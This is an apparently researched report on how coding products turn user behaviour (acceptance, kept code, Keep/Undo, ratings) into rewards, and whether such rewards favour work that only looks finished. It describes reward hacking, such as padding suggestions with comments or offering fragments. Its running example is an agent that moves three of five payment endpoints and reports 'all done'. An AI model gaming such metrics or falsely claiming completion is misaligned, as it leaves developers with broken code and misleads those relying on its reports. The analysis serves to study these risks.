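# User behaviour as a reward for coding assistants and agents, and whether it favours work that only looks finished

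## What a coding product records and how it becomes a reward

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code, uses a large language model (a neural network that produces text and code) to write or change software for a developer. Because the developer works inside the product, the company that runs it can record whether the developer accepts a suggestion, deletes it an hour later, complains about it, or stops using the product. Companies train models on these records and also use them to help choose which version to release. A *product signal* is a record of user behaviour used to judge the model's output.

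Product signals are plentiful and come from people doing real work. But they measure what users did, and users can be mistaken about the state of the work. A model trained on these signals might therefore get better at programming or at making users think the programming is finished.

### Completions and agents

Code completion is the older kind of assistance. As the developer types, the model proposes the next few words or lines at the cursor, and the developer either presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. The proposal has to fit between the code before the cursor and the code after it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, general chat models often fail at this because they repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. The developer can see the whole proposal when deciding whether to accept it, and it is usually short enough to read at a glance.

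An agent receives a task instead of a cursor position. It reads files, edits several of them, runs terminal commands such as the project's tests, looks at the results and continues working. When it stops, it writes a closing message, the *completion report*, on what it did and whether it worked. According to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*, Copilot's agent by default writes the files without asking and lets the user click Keep or Undo afterwards.

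Agents now take on jobs too large for anyone to follow line by line. *Introducing Projects* (Robbins and Lindh) describes a feature Cursor launched in September 2026 that tracks a body of work over months and delegates parts of it to thousands of subordinate agents. The larger the job, the more the user depends on the agent's final report. Unlike a developer who accepts a code completion, one who accepts an agent's work has often judged the agent's description of the code rather than the code itself.

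### The signals

Some signals are *explicit ratings*, in which the user deliberately judges the output, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rest are *implicit signals*, which users produce while trying to do something else.

| Signal | What the user does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Takes a suggestion, or clicks Keep on an agent's edits | Implicit |
| Rejection | Types past a suggestion, or clicks Undo | Implicit |
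| Modification | Rewrites part of the accepted code | Implicit |
| Code survival | Leaves the agent's code in place until some later point, usually the commit (the moment a developer saves a set of changes to the project's history) | Implicit |
| Permission decision | Allows or refuses a command the agent wants to run | Implicit |
| Interruption | Stops the agent while it is working | Implicit |
| Follow-up | Approves, corrects or moves on in the next message | Implicit |
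| Retry | Asks for the same thing again | Implicit |
| Abandonment | Ends the session without the result | Implicit |
| Return visit | Comes back the next day, or does not | Implicit |
| Cancelled subscription | Stops paying | Implicit |
| Thumb | Clicks up or down on an answer | Explicit |
| Survey answer | Rates a session when the product asks | Explicit |
| Written feedback | Sends the company a report | Explicit |

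GitHub's March 2026 notice on Copilot's interaction data lists outputs that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, how the user moves through the project, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Cursor also tracks what happens to the code later. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor engineers Heule and Katz, describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. (The harness is the software around a model that supplies it with tools and context.) Cursor also has a second language model read the user's reply to the agent and judge whether the user was satisfied. The same analysis includes speed, token use and the number of tool calls, which measure how the agent ran rather than how the user responded.

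A coding product can record in detail what follows a single request. For example, Anthropic offers organisations that use Claude Code an optional trace that links each prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed from it, and separately records the time the agent spent waiting for permission. An organisation sends this trace to its own collector, separately from Anthropic's operational telemetry.

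The same implicit signal can mean different things. A developer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code because nobody ran it. An explicit rating is easier to interpret but takes effort from the user. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence. Its framework collects users' ratings of coding agents, trains a model to predict satisfaction, and uses the ratings and predictions to compare agent designs.

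### Three uses of a signal

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a coding agent, the policy is the model itself, and its actions are writing text, running commands and making edits. Changing the policy means changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network.

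The score, called the *reward*, is a single number that a program computes from whatever the designers chose to count. Training raises the average reward without any information about the purpose behind it.

A program cannot directly measure usefulness to a developer, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Acceptance is one proxy, since people tend to accept suggestions that help them, but a higher acceptance rate can fail to reflect greater usefulness. GitHub tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions.

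*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to do well on a measure of complexity. GitHub had a real case in which an early version of its completion model drifted towards longer suggestions and padded them with comments, until the engineers penalised needless commentary. Neither case requires a wish to deceive, because training makes behaviour that scores well, such as padding, more common.

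A product signal can be used directly as the reward. Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company serves a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and can ship the next version after about five hours.

The signal can also select or weight training examples. A company might go through stored sessions, keep those in which the user kept the code, and train the model to imitate them. The arithmetic is close to that of reinforcement learning. Write *x* for a request, *y* for the model's output, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the policy gives that output. Training then adjusts the weights so as to increase the sum

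*w*₁ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₁) + *w*₂ log π(*y*₂ | *x*₂) + …

where each *w* says how much an example counts. With a filter, *w* is 1 for the sessions that pass and 0 for the others. With weighting, a session whose code survived for a month could count for more than one whose code lasted a day. A basic form of reinforcement learning sets *w* to the reward minus an average reward, so that *w* can be negative and training can make an output less probable. It also takes the outputs from the model it is currently training, which engineers call working *on-policy*. A filter only promotes. An output that fails it drops out of the data, and no penalty follows.

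Finally, a company can use the signal to choose which model to release. In an A/B test, the company shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. GitHub releases a completion model only if it shows statistically significant improvements in use, on measures that include acceptance rate and the number of characters that users accept and keep. Cursor also runs A/B tests on versions of its harness. Used this way, the signal doesn't change the model's weights, but it still affects what users get, because a candidate that does better on these measures is more likely to be released, whatever the reason for the users' behaviour. A company that keeps user signals out of training can therefore still bring in their biases when it chooses between candidates.

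### An agent that finishes three endpoints of five

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to move five payment endpoints from one provider to another. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts one kind of request. These endpoints charge a card, save a card, list past payments, issue refunds and renew subscriptions. The agent moves the first three, and they work. It then stops, with refunds and renewals still going to the old provider.

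The assistant can deliver the same code with either of two closing messages. One is a cheerful "all done" with a short account of the new provider's advantages. The other is a *candid partial report*, in which the assistant says that charging, saving and listing have moved to the new provider and their tests pass, but refunds and renewals have not moved and will break when the old account closes.

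| Record | After "all done" | After the candid partial report |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, commands, test output | Three endpoints changed | The same |
| Keep or Undo | Keep, if the edits look sound | Keep, or Undo if the developer does not want a half-moved system |
| Follow-up | Thanks, or a request for some other feature; a correction if the developer checks | An instruction to finish refunds and renewals, or a complaint that they are missing |
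| Code survival | Whatever remains of the three changes at the commit | The same measure, on the same three changes or on more code if the agent goes on |
| Thumb, if any | A click that may come before the developer knows of the gap | A click from a developer who knows of it |
| End of session | An early end, which looks like success | A longer session, or an early end if the developer gives up on the agent |
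| Later events | A new session with an error message when a refund fails, or no record if a colleague repairs it by hand | Further work on the two endpoints, or no record if the developer finishes them by hand |

None of these entries records how many endpoints the agent moved. To get that number from the edits, a person or program would have to compare them with the request. Code survival, at least as Heule and Katz define it, does not provide the number either, because it covers only changes the agent proposed, and the agent proposed none for the two missing endpoints.

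The two cases also differ in timing. After the candid partial report, any displeasure from the developer reaches the log within minutes. After "all done", it arrives when a customer asks for a refund, and by then the company may already have set the reward for the session. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job, but a developer who believed "all done" would also move on.

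### Whose behaviour the companies may use

Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained models on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out in the privacy settings. Opting out stops collection from that point on, and users who had already refused to share data for product improvement remain opted out. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are excluded, and ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that student and teacher accounts are too. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on files stored in private repositories ("at rest"), but prompts, suggestions and snippets that arise while someone uses Copilot in a private repository can still be used for training. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, where the user's opt-out also applies,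 but does not share it with outside model providers.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asks people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether the company may train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they do not. According to its *Data usage* page, the company does not train generative models on business customers' code and prompts unless the customer has chosen to provide them, for instance by joining a partner programme.

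Anthropic has separate rules for explicit ratings. When a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for model training, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. Claude Code also occasionally asks users how a session is going. This survey records only the rating, and it runs by default even for customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. Anthropic bars the answers from training, so they can't be used as a reward, but it can still use them to judge the product, and it calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric".

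Cursor does not train on a user's data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, the company may store prompts, code, and "editor actions" and train its models on them, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such documents, recorded a revision in July 2026 that left this permission in place. Individuals choose the setting for themselves. For teams it is on by default, and an administrator can lock it, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. More than half of users have Privacy Mode on, according to the company's security page as quoted in a user's post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

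All three arrangements tilt the training data towards individuals on personal plans, because business teams contribute less or nothing. That could matter for the payment example, since a team with code review has a second person who might notice the missing refunds.

Permission to train on a signal doesn't show that the signal is used as the reward. In November 2026, after a theft of data, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* confirmed that the company had stored agent traces from sessions outside Privacy Mode and was permitted to train on them. That confirmation doesn't establish how Cursor used those particular traces. GitHub reports that acceptance rates rose in several languages after it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees. The rise could have come from rewarding acceptance, imitating accepted code, or simply adding more realistic training examples,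 and GitHub does not specify which it did. Anthropic's data terms do not specify a reward. Cursor has disclosed more than its terms require. Jackson and colleagues confirm that user responses feed into Composer's reward and report test results for lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, but they do not publish the formula that combines the signals.

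## Acceptance of suggested code

Each time a completion tool shows a suggestion, it can log within seconds whether the developer presses Tab to accept it. Researchers have studied what makes developers accept suggestions and whether the accepted suggestions save them time.

### How a keystroke becomes a label

An acceptance is easy to log because it takes a deliberate keystroke. A rejection often has no keystroke of its own, so the tool's designers have to decide what counts as a rejection. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) analysed Copilot records in which developers rejected a suggestion simply by continuing to type. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a narrower measure, the cancel rate, which counts only pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. Those actions are more likely to mean that the suggestion annoyed the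 developer.

A third option is a time limit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method for training a completion model on live users. The reward is a label from the editor plugin, which records an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. Under this rule, a developer who reads a long function for twelve seconds and then accepts it is recorded as having rejected it. Few people need ten seconds to read half a line, so the limit may favour short suggestions even where developers would have accepted long ones just as often. RLinf's results don't show whether this happens, because the team had too few real users and replaced their labels with scores from another language model. On that model's ten-point scale, the trained model rose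 from 4.5 to 6.9.

The acceptance label is noisy too. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it, and that they sometimes reject one by accident.

### What a suggestion is worth

The Copilot records came from 535 people at Microsoft, mostly software engineers and researchers, who wrote Python over two weeks. They accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions Copilot showed them, or about 20%, although the paper gives the figure as 21.4%. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to know when Copilot should show a suggestion, and they began by defining the value of a suggestion in terms of time.

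Let *W* be the time the developer would need to write the code unaided, *V* the time to read and check the suggestion, *E* the time to edit it after accepting, and *L* any time spent waiting for it to appear. The developer accepts with probability *p*. Checking takes time in either case. After an acceptance the developer edits, and after a rejection the developer writes the code by hand. If a rejected suggestion gives no help with that writing, the expected time saved, which the authors call the suggestion's *utility*, is

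utility = *W* − [*V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W*] − *L* = *p*(*W* − *E*) − *V* − *L*

The suggestion is worth showing when this is above zero, which happens when *p* exceeds a threshold:

P∗ = (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*)

The formula assumes that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code. It also omits what a developer learns from a suggestion before rejecting it, which the authors acknowledge can be useful.

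Acceptance is only one term in the utility, so a suggestion that is accepted more often can still save less time. Suppose a function would take 60 seconds to write, 15 to edit, 8 to check and 1 to wait for. P∗ is then 9/45, or 0.2. If developers accept such functions 40% of the time, each one shown saves 9 seconds on average. Now suppose a fragment would take 2 seconds to type and half a second to check, with no editing or waiting. If developers accept such fragments 90% of the time, each one shown saves 1.3 seconds on average, about a seventh as much as the function.

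The researchers could not use the full formula because they could not estimate the times. Their best predictor of checking time explained 13% of the variation, hardly better than guessing the median every time, and editing and writing times looked even harder to predict. They could predict only acceptance reasonably well, so they hid suggestions whose predicted acceptance was low. They were open about using acceptance, a keystroke that is easy to log, as a practical substitute for time saved, which could not be measured.

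Hiding suggestions also changes the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which developers would have rejected 91.3%. If developers accept 225 of 1,000 suggestions without the filter, it would hide 529, including 46 they would have accepted. They would then accept 179 of the remaining 471, or 38%. The rate would rise by more than two-thirds, even though developers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The paper reports a rate of 45.6%, which it calls a likely overestimate, but its formula treats the lost acceptances as a share of accepted suggestions when it should use a share of all suggestions.

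That may still be a good trade, since the filter also spares them 483 interruptions, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone. Cursor reported a similar pattern after training its Tab completion model on live users, with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and developers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement would then come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

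### What the developer was doing at the time

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on things the log does not contain. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, choosing from twelve states such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. Mozannar and colleagues used 1,096 of these suggestions to build two predictors of acceptance, one from the logged data alone and one that also used the labelled states. Adding the states raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6% on programmers left out of the training data. The sample is small and people labelled their states from memory, but these limits are unlikely to account for a gain of more than twenty points.

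Acceptance also varies with circumstances in larger datasets. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) covers 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Developers there accepted suggestions more often if they or their project had a history of accepting them, or if they used an older version of the editor. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues found in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends.

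Much of this variation is noise for a company that trains on acceptance. The same suggestion earns a reward from one developer and none from another who is busy reading documentation. A live user normally sees one suggestion per request, so the company can't cancel out the user's mood by comparing several answers to the same request. Over millions of labels, the noise averages out if it is unrelated to what the model wrote. But if users consistently prefer one kind of suggestion, training will push the model towards it.

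### The pull towards fragments

One such preference could be for short suggestions. Suppose a correct answer has three lines and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. A developer who accepts only correct code would then accept the whole answer 73% of the time and the first line alone 90% of the time. In practice errors cluster, because a model that has misread the task will probably get every line wrong, so the acceptance rate for the whole answer is higher than 73%. But it can't exceed 90%, so the first line alone is always at least as likely to be accepted.

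Mozannar and colleagues tested for this preference in their Copilot data. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the text of the prompt and the suggestion, then used it to rank candidate completions for 164 short Python problems with known solutions. The candidates for each problem were every opening portion of the correct solution, from its first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete code. No candidate contained an error, so the complete solution was the best choice.

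When the prompt contained only the problem's description, the top-ranked candidates were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it also contained the first one, two or three lines of the solution, the top candidate came from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40 problems, it was only the first token. In those cases, a tool that always displayed the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance would have shown just that token, even though it had the full solution.

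The authors describe several limits of the experiment. Their predictor was trained only on suggestions Copilot showed, and if those were mostly short, it may have learned Copilot's tendencies as well as developers' preferences. It also used a numerical summary of each text, and a language model trained directly on acceptance might rank differently. No developer saw the ranked candidates, so the result concerns a learned prediction of acceptance. A company that trained a reward model on its logs would also be optimising such a prediction.

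Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub foresaw a related trick, in which a coding assistant cuts each suggestion in half and shows the halves one after the other. This would probably turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections, but the developer would gain nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. In the payment example, suppose the agent has an independent 0.9 probability of moving each endpoint correctly, and the developer clicks Undo if any edit is wrong. The developer would keep the edits 59% of the time if the agent moved all five endpoints, and 73% of the time if it moved only three. An agent trained on Keep and Undo would therefore do better by stopping early, provided the developer doesn't notice the missing work, and saying "all done" makes the developer less likely to notice. This is a prediction for agents, because the ranking experiment covered only completions.

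### Counting characters instead

GitHub saw that acceptance could favour short suggestions, so it also began to optimise for accepted-and-retained characters. A one-word suggestion adds little to that count even if people usually accept it. GitHub reports that a later completion model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

The early model that padded its suggestions with comments came from the same project. GitHub's reinforcement learning rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub does not attribute the padding to any one part of the reward, so the retained-characters measure may not have contributed. Still, the episode shows that suggestions can become too long as well as too short. Comments cannot break a program, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to delete them.

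Codeium, a rival completion tool, built its evaluation around a measure called characters per opportunity. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post for the company, defines it as a product of five factors:

- the share of opportunities (keystrokes and other edits) at which the tool attempts a suggestion
- the share of attempts that reach the developer in time
- the share of shown suggestions that the developer accepts
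- the average number of tokens in an accepted suggestion
- the average number of characters in a token

Multiplying the factors together cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves the number of accepted characters per opportunity. Nick argues that a company can't raise this measure much except by improving the product.

The argument works against the tricks he has in mind. Hiding doubtful suggestions raises the acceptance rate, but it can't add accepted characters. Slow suggestions count against the tool, because developers have moved on before the suggestions appear. Codeium once tested a completion model with 60% more weights. The acceptance rate rose by several percentage points, but the model was slower on the same hardware, and the extra delay led to a net drop in characters per opportunity.

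The table extends the three-line example, with 30 characters per line, to include a version padded with a needless 60-character comment. The comment is assumed to put off some developers and lower acceptance to 0.65.

| What the model offers | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per offer |
|---|---|---|
| First line only | 90% | 27 |
| All three lines | 73% | 66 |
| All three lines and a needless comment | 65% | 98 |

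The fragment scores highest on acceptance and the padded version scores highest on characters per opportunity, so neither measure ranks the plain three lines first. Characters per opportunity also counts text when it is accepted, so code that the developer deletes a minute later still counts in full. GitHub's comment-heavy model shows that padding is a practical concern, and the claim that the measure cannot be gamed is too strong.

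Nick does not test the measure against time saved or working software either. He concedes that developers "feel" acceptance, because each press of Tab is a small pleasure, so he would give up a little of what he calls real value for a large gain in acceptance. A company that follows this advice is knowingly optimising for how helpful the tool seems.

*Mellum* (2025) describes a code completion model from JetBrains, which makes programming editors. It uses both the acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all code written in the editor that came from completion. This ratio falls when a tool offers only fragments and leaves the developer to type the rest. Padding can also inflate it, since a comment inserted by the tool counts as completed code.

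### Acceptance and productivity

The best evidence in favour of acceptance comes from GitHub's 2022 study. Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity. The acceptance rate correlated better with that score than any other usage measure they tried, at 0.24. Accepted characters per opportunity, which Codeium uses under another name, had a correlation of 0.19. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the score.

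This last result surprised the authors, who had expected lasting code to matter more. They argue that developers may value code that does not survive because it can be a useful template to rework. That is a reasonable defence of acceptance over stricter measures, but the correlation of 0.24 is weak, with acceptance accounting for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The authors recommend acceptance for comparing small changes to a model, but advise against making it the sole criterion of quality. They also warn that feeling productive and being productive can differ.

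In RealHumanEval, Mozannar and colleagues gave 243 participants, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks in a web editor, with hidden tests to check the answers. Some participants had no AI help, and the others had one of seven models, either as code completion or as chat. Two of the models were versions of CodeLlama with 7 and 34 billion parameters. In the completion groups, participants accepted 9% of the smaller model's suggestions and 5% of the larger one's, and rated the larger model as less helpful. Yet people with the larger model spent 64 seconds less per task than those without AI, while people with the smaller model spent 10 seconds more.

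Several of these differences could be due to chance, including the gap between 9% and 5%. The chat groups give firmer evidence. Participants with the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%), but they copied code from its answers no more often (27% of messages against 29%). Participants' comments suggest they disliked the larger model because its completions often seemed unrelated to the surrounding code and its chat answers took about ten seconds, against five for the smaller model. A company that chose between the two by acceptance or copying would probably have picked the one that helped less. The tasks were short and the models are now old, but this is direct evidence that people can accept more code from the model they prefer while getting worse results with it.

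Developers in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

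These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in Cursor. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often needed to make major changes. The trial did not test whether tasks with more acceptances went faster, so it provides no direct evidence about acceptance as a signal. It does weaken the 2022 study's support for acceptance, which depends on perceived productivity being a fair guide to actual productivity, because the developers in the trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

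The slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Some also ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

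So AI has improved considerably since that experiment and probably does speed up such developers now, but their estimates of the speedup are still unreliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group when asked how much AI had increased the value of their work.

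Researchers can measure a gain without asking users for their impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot measured the script's running time, which the agent's closing message could not affect.

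Accepting suggested code can also create work for a developer's colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies and found that coding agents raised developers' coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the companies' software output. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent a larger share of it back for revision, after the tool had already logged the developer's acceptance.

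## Whether accepted code stays in the project

Code survival is a stricter test than acceptance because the code must still be in the project at a later check. But code also survives when a developer leaves it alone, so the record is the same whether they read and approved it or never opened the file.

### Counting the lines that survive

Measuring survival requires tracking which lines the agent wrote and what happened to each. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *SWE-chat*, a dataset of recorded sessions with coding agents, by replaying the agent's edits in order. They start from the files as they were before the agent began and tag each line as old or agent-written after every edit. They then compare the agent's last version with the one the user committed. Each agent-written line has one of four outcomes: the user commits it, rewrites it or deletes it, or the agent itself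 replaces it.

The researchers compute two rates from these counts:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote along the way

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines in the agent's final version

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones after a test fails. It has written 120 lines, and its final version has 100. If the user commits 75 of those, the coding efficiency is 62.5% and the survival rate is 75%.

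In SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Agents overwrote 8.1% of the lines they produced, and users deleted 29.8% and rewrote the few others that were lost. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form, so users had rarely moved that code to another file or reworked it.

If the two rates were used as rewards, coding efficiency would penalise an agent for repairing its own mistake, even if it did so before the user saw the code. The survival rate would not penalise such repairs, but it also would not penalise the agent for code that the user rejected if the agent replaced it. This omission is serious because the agents in SWE-chat typically overwrote their own code after the user had objected and asked for a new implementation.

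Lines of code are harder to trace after they are committed. Developers often combine or reorder commits, and Git, the system that stores a project's history, may then credit a line to a different commit. Entire, the company whose tool records the SWE-chat sessions, keeps a lasting link between a session and its commit, but not between a session and individual lines. Git AI, a tool that is now part of OpenAI, is designed to preserve line-by-line attribution through these changes.

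A company that rewards code survival must also choose a *label window*, the time between the agent's output and when the company sets the reward. SWE-chat measures survival at the commit, while Cursor's Keep Rate measures it after fixed intervals. A longer window catches more of the faults that surface late, but it delays the labels and includes more changes unrelated to quality.

### Who is in SWE-chat

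Developers join the dataset by installing Entire's command-line tool, turning on its logging and publishing the session records alongside their code in a public GitHub repository. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. It covers eight widely used agents, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

These users are early adopters willing to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The dataset contains no private company code. It also lacks many failed sessions, because the tool makes a permanent record only when the user or agent commits code, according to Entire's *core concepts* page. If a user throws everything away, the outcome is *censored*, meaning that the records do not show it. The dataset therefore probably overstates how much agent code people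 keep. The survival figures also cover only the 47.7% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously.

The make-up of the sample also affects the results. Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, and 59.4% in September. Agents may have improved in those months, but the number of repositories also rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from better agents and how much from different users and projects.

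### More code kept, more vulnerabilities found

Baumann and colleagues divide sessions by who wrote the committed code. In *human-only* sessions the user wrote all of it, perhaps with the agent's help in understanding or debugging. In *collaborative* sessions both contributed. In *vibe coding* sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

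The researchers also used Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known risky patterns without running it. They scanned each project before and after a commit and counted the new findings in the files the commit had changed.

| Mode | Share of sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.12 |
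| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 62.6% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, but these commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security findings per line as collaborative commits and 3.8 times as many as human-only ones. A reward based on how much of the agent's code users keep would favour vibe-coding sessions, even though their code had the most security findings per line.

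Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher retention. The agent may have produced code closer to what the user wanted, or the user may have checked it less. The vulnerability figures fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first, since an agent can build exactly what the user asked for and still leave a security hole in it.

A simple model shows why less checking would be a problem for the reward. Suppose a share *q* of the agent's code has faults that a careful reader would notice, and the user reads a share *r* of the code, chosen without regard to where the faults are. If the user removes all the faulty code they read and keeps everything else, then

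survival = 1 − *rq*

An agent with faults in 20% of its code scores 0.82 if its user reads 90% of the code, while a worse agent, with faults in 40%, scores 0.88 if its user reads only 30%. Training on survival can therefore raise the reward by lowering the fault rate *q*, as intended, or by lowering *r*, the share of the code that the user reads. An agent could lower *r* by writing more code than anyone wants to read, or by ending with a confident report that makes checking seem unnecessary. SWE-chat does not test whether agents learn to do this.

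Vibe coders still intervened often. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response) and pushed back in the next message in 45.7%, for a total of about half. Pushback was about equally common in all three modes. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, so users initiated most of the corrections.

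This only somewhat weakens the case that vibe coders paid less attention, because people can object to what a program does without reading its code. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. A screenshot would not reveal an unsafe database query. The pushback figure is also not a failure rate, because it includes users who changed their minds and because the language model that labelled the messages agreed with human judges on only 79% of a test set about whether a message was pushback at all.

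The vulnerability comparison also has limits. A third of the findings came from one rule about build scripts, which flags references to outside components by a label that can later point to different code. Another 13% concerned file paths built from unchecked input in JavaScript. These are real risks, but a matched pattern doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. If vibe coders set up more automated builds, that alone will raise their rate. Semgrep also doesn't check whether the agent did what the user asked. In the payment example, it could pass the three finished endpoints without detecting that two were missing.

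The rate for all modes together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines scanned. Human-only and collaborative commits supplied the rest, and any large copied or generated files in them could have lowered those commits' rate of findings per line.

Other studies find smaller differences or the opposite result. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) allowed for differences between projects and found that agents introduced Semgrep findings at 1.14 times the human rate per line, and severe ones at 1.51 times. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched for a narrower set of patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' contributions and 4.6% of people's. The threefold gap in SWE-chat may therefore reflect the projects and users in each mode as much as agent-written code in general. Whatever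 the size of the gap, survival is still a problem as a reward, because users keep code when they haven't noticed its faults.

### What happens after the merge

A longer label window gives faults more time to surface, but the evidence suggests that this only partly separates good code from code that nobody has read. The reason for a later change appears to be more informative than how long the code lasted before it.

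Most of this evidence comes from *pull requests*, sets of changes that a person or agent asks a project to merge into its shared code. Many studies use AIDev, a collection of public pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they describe older agents. A merge in this collection is weak evidence that a person read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84.0% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

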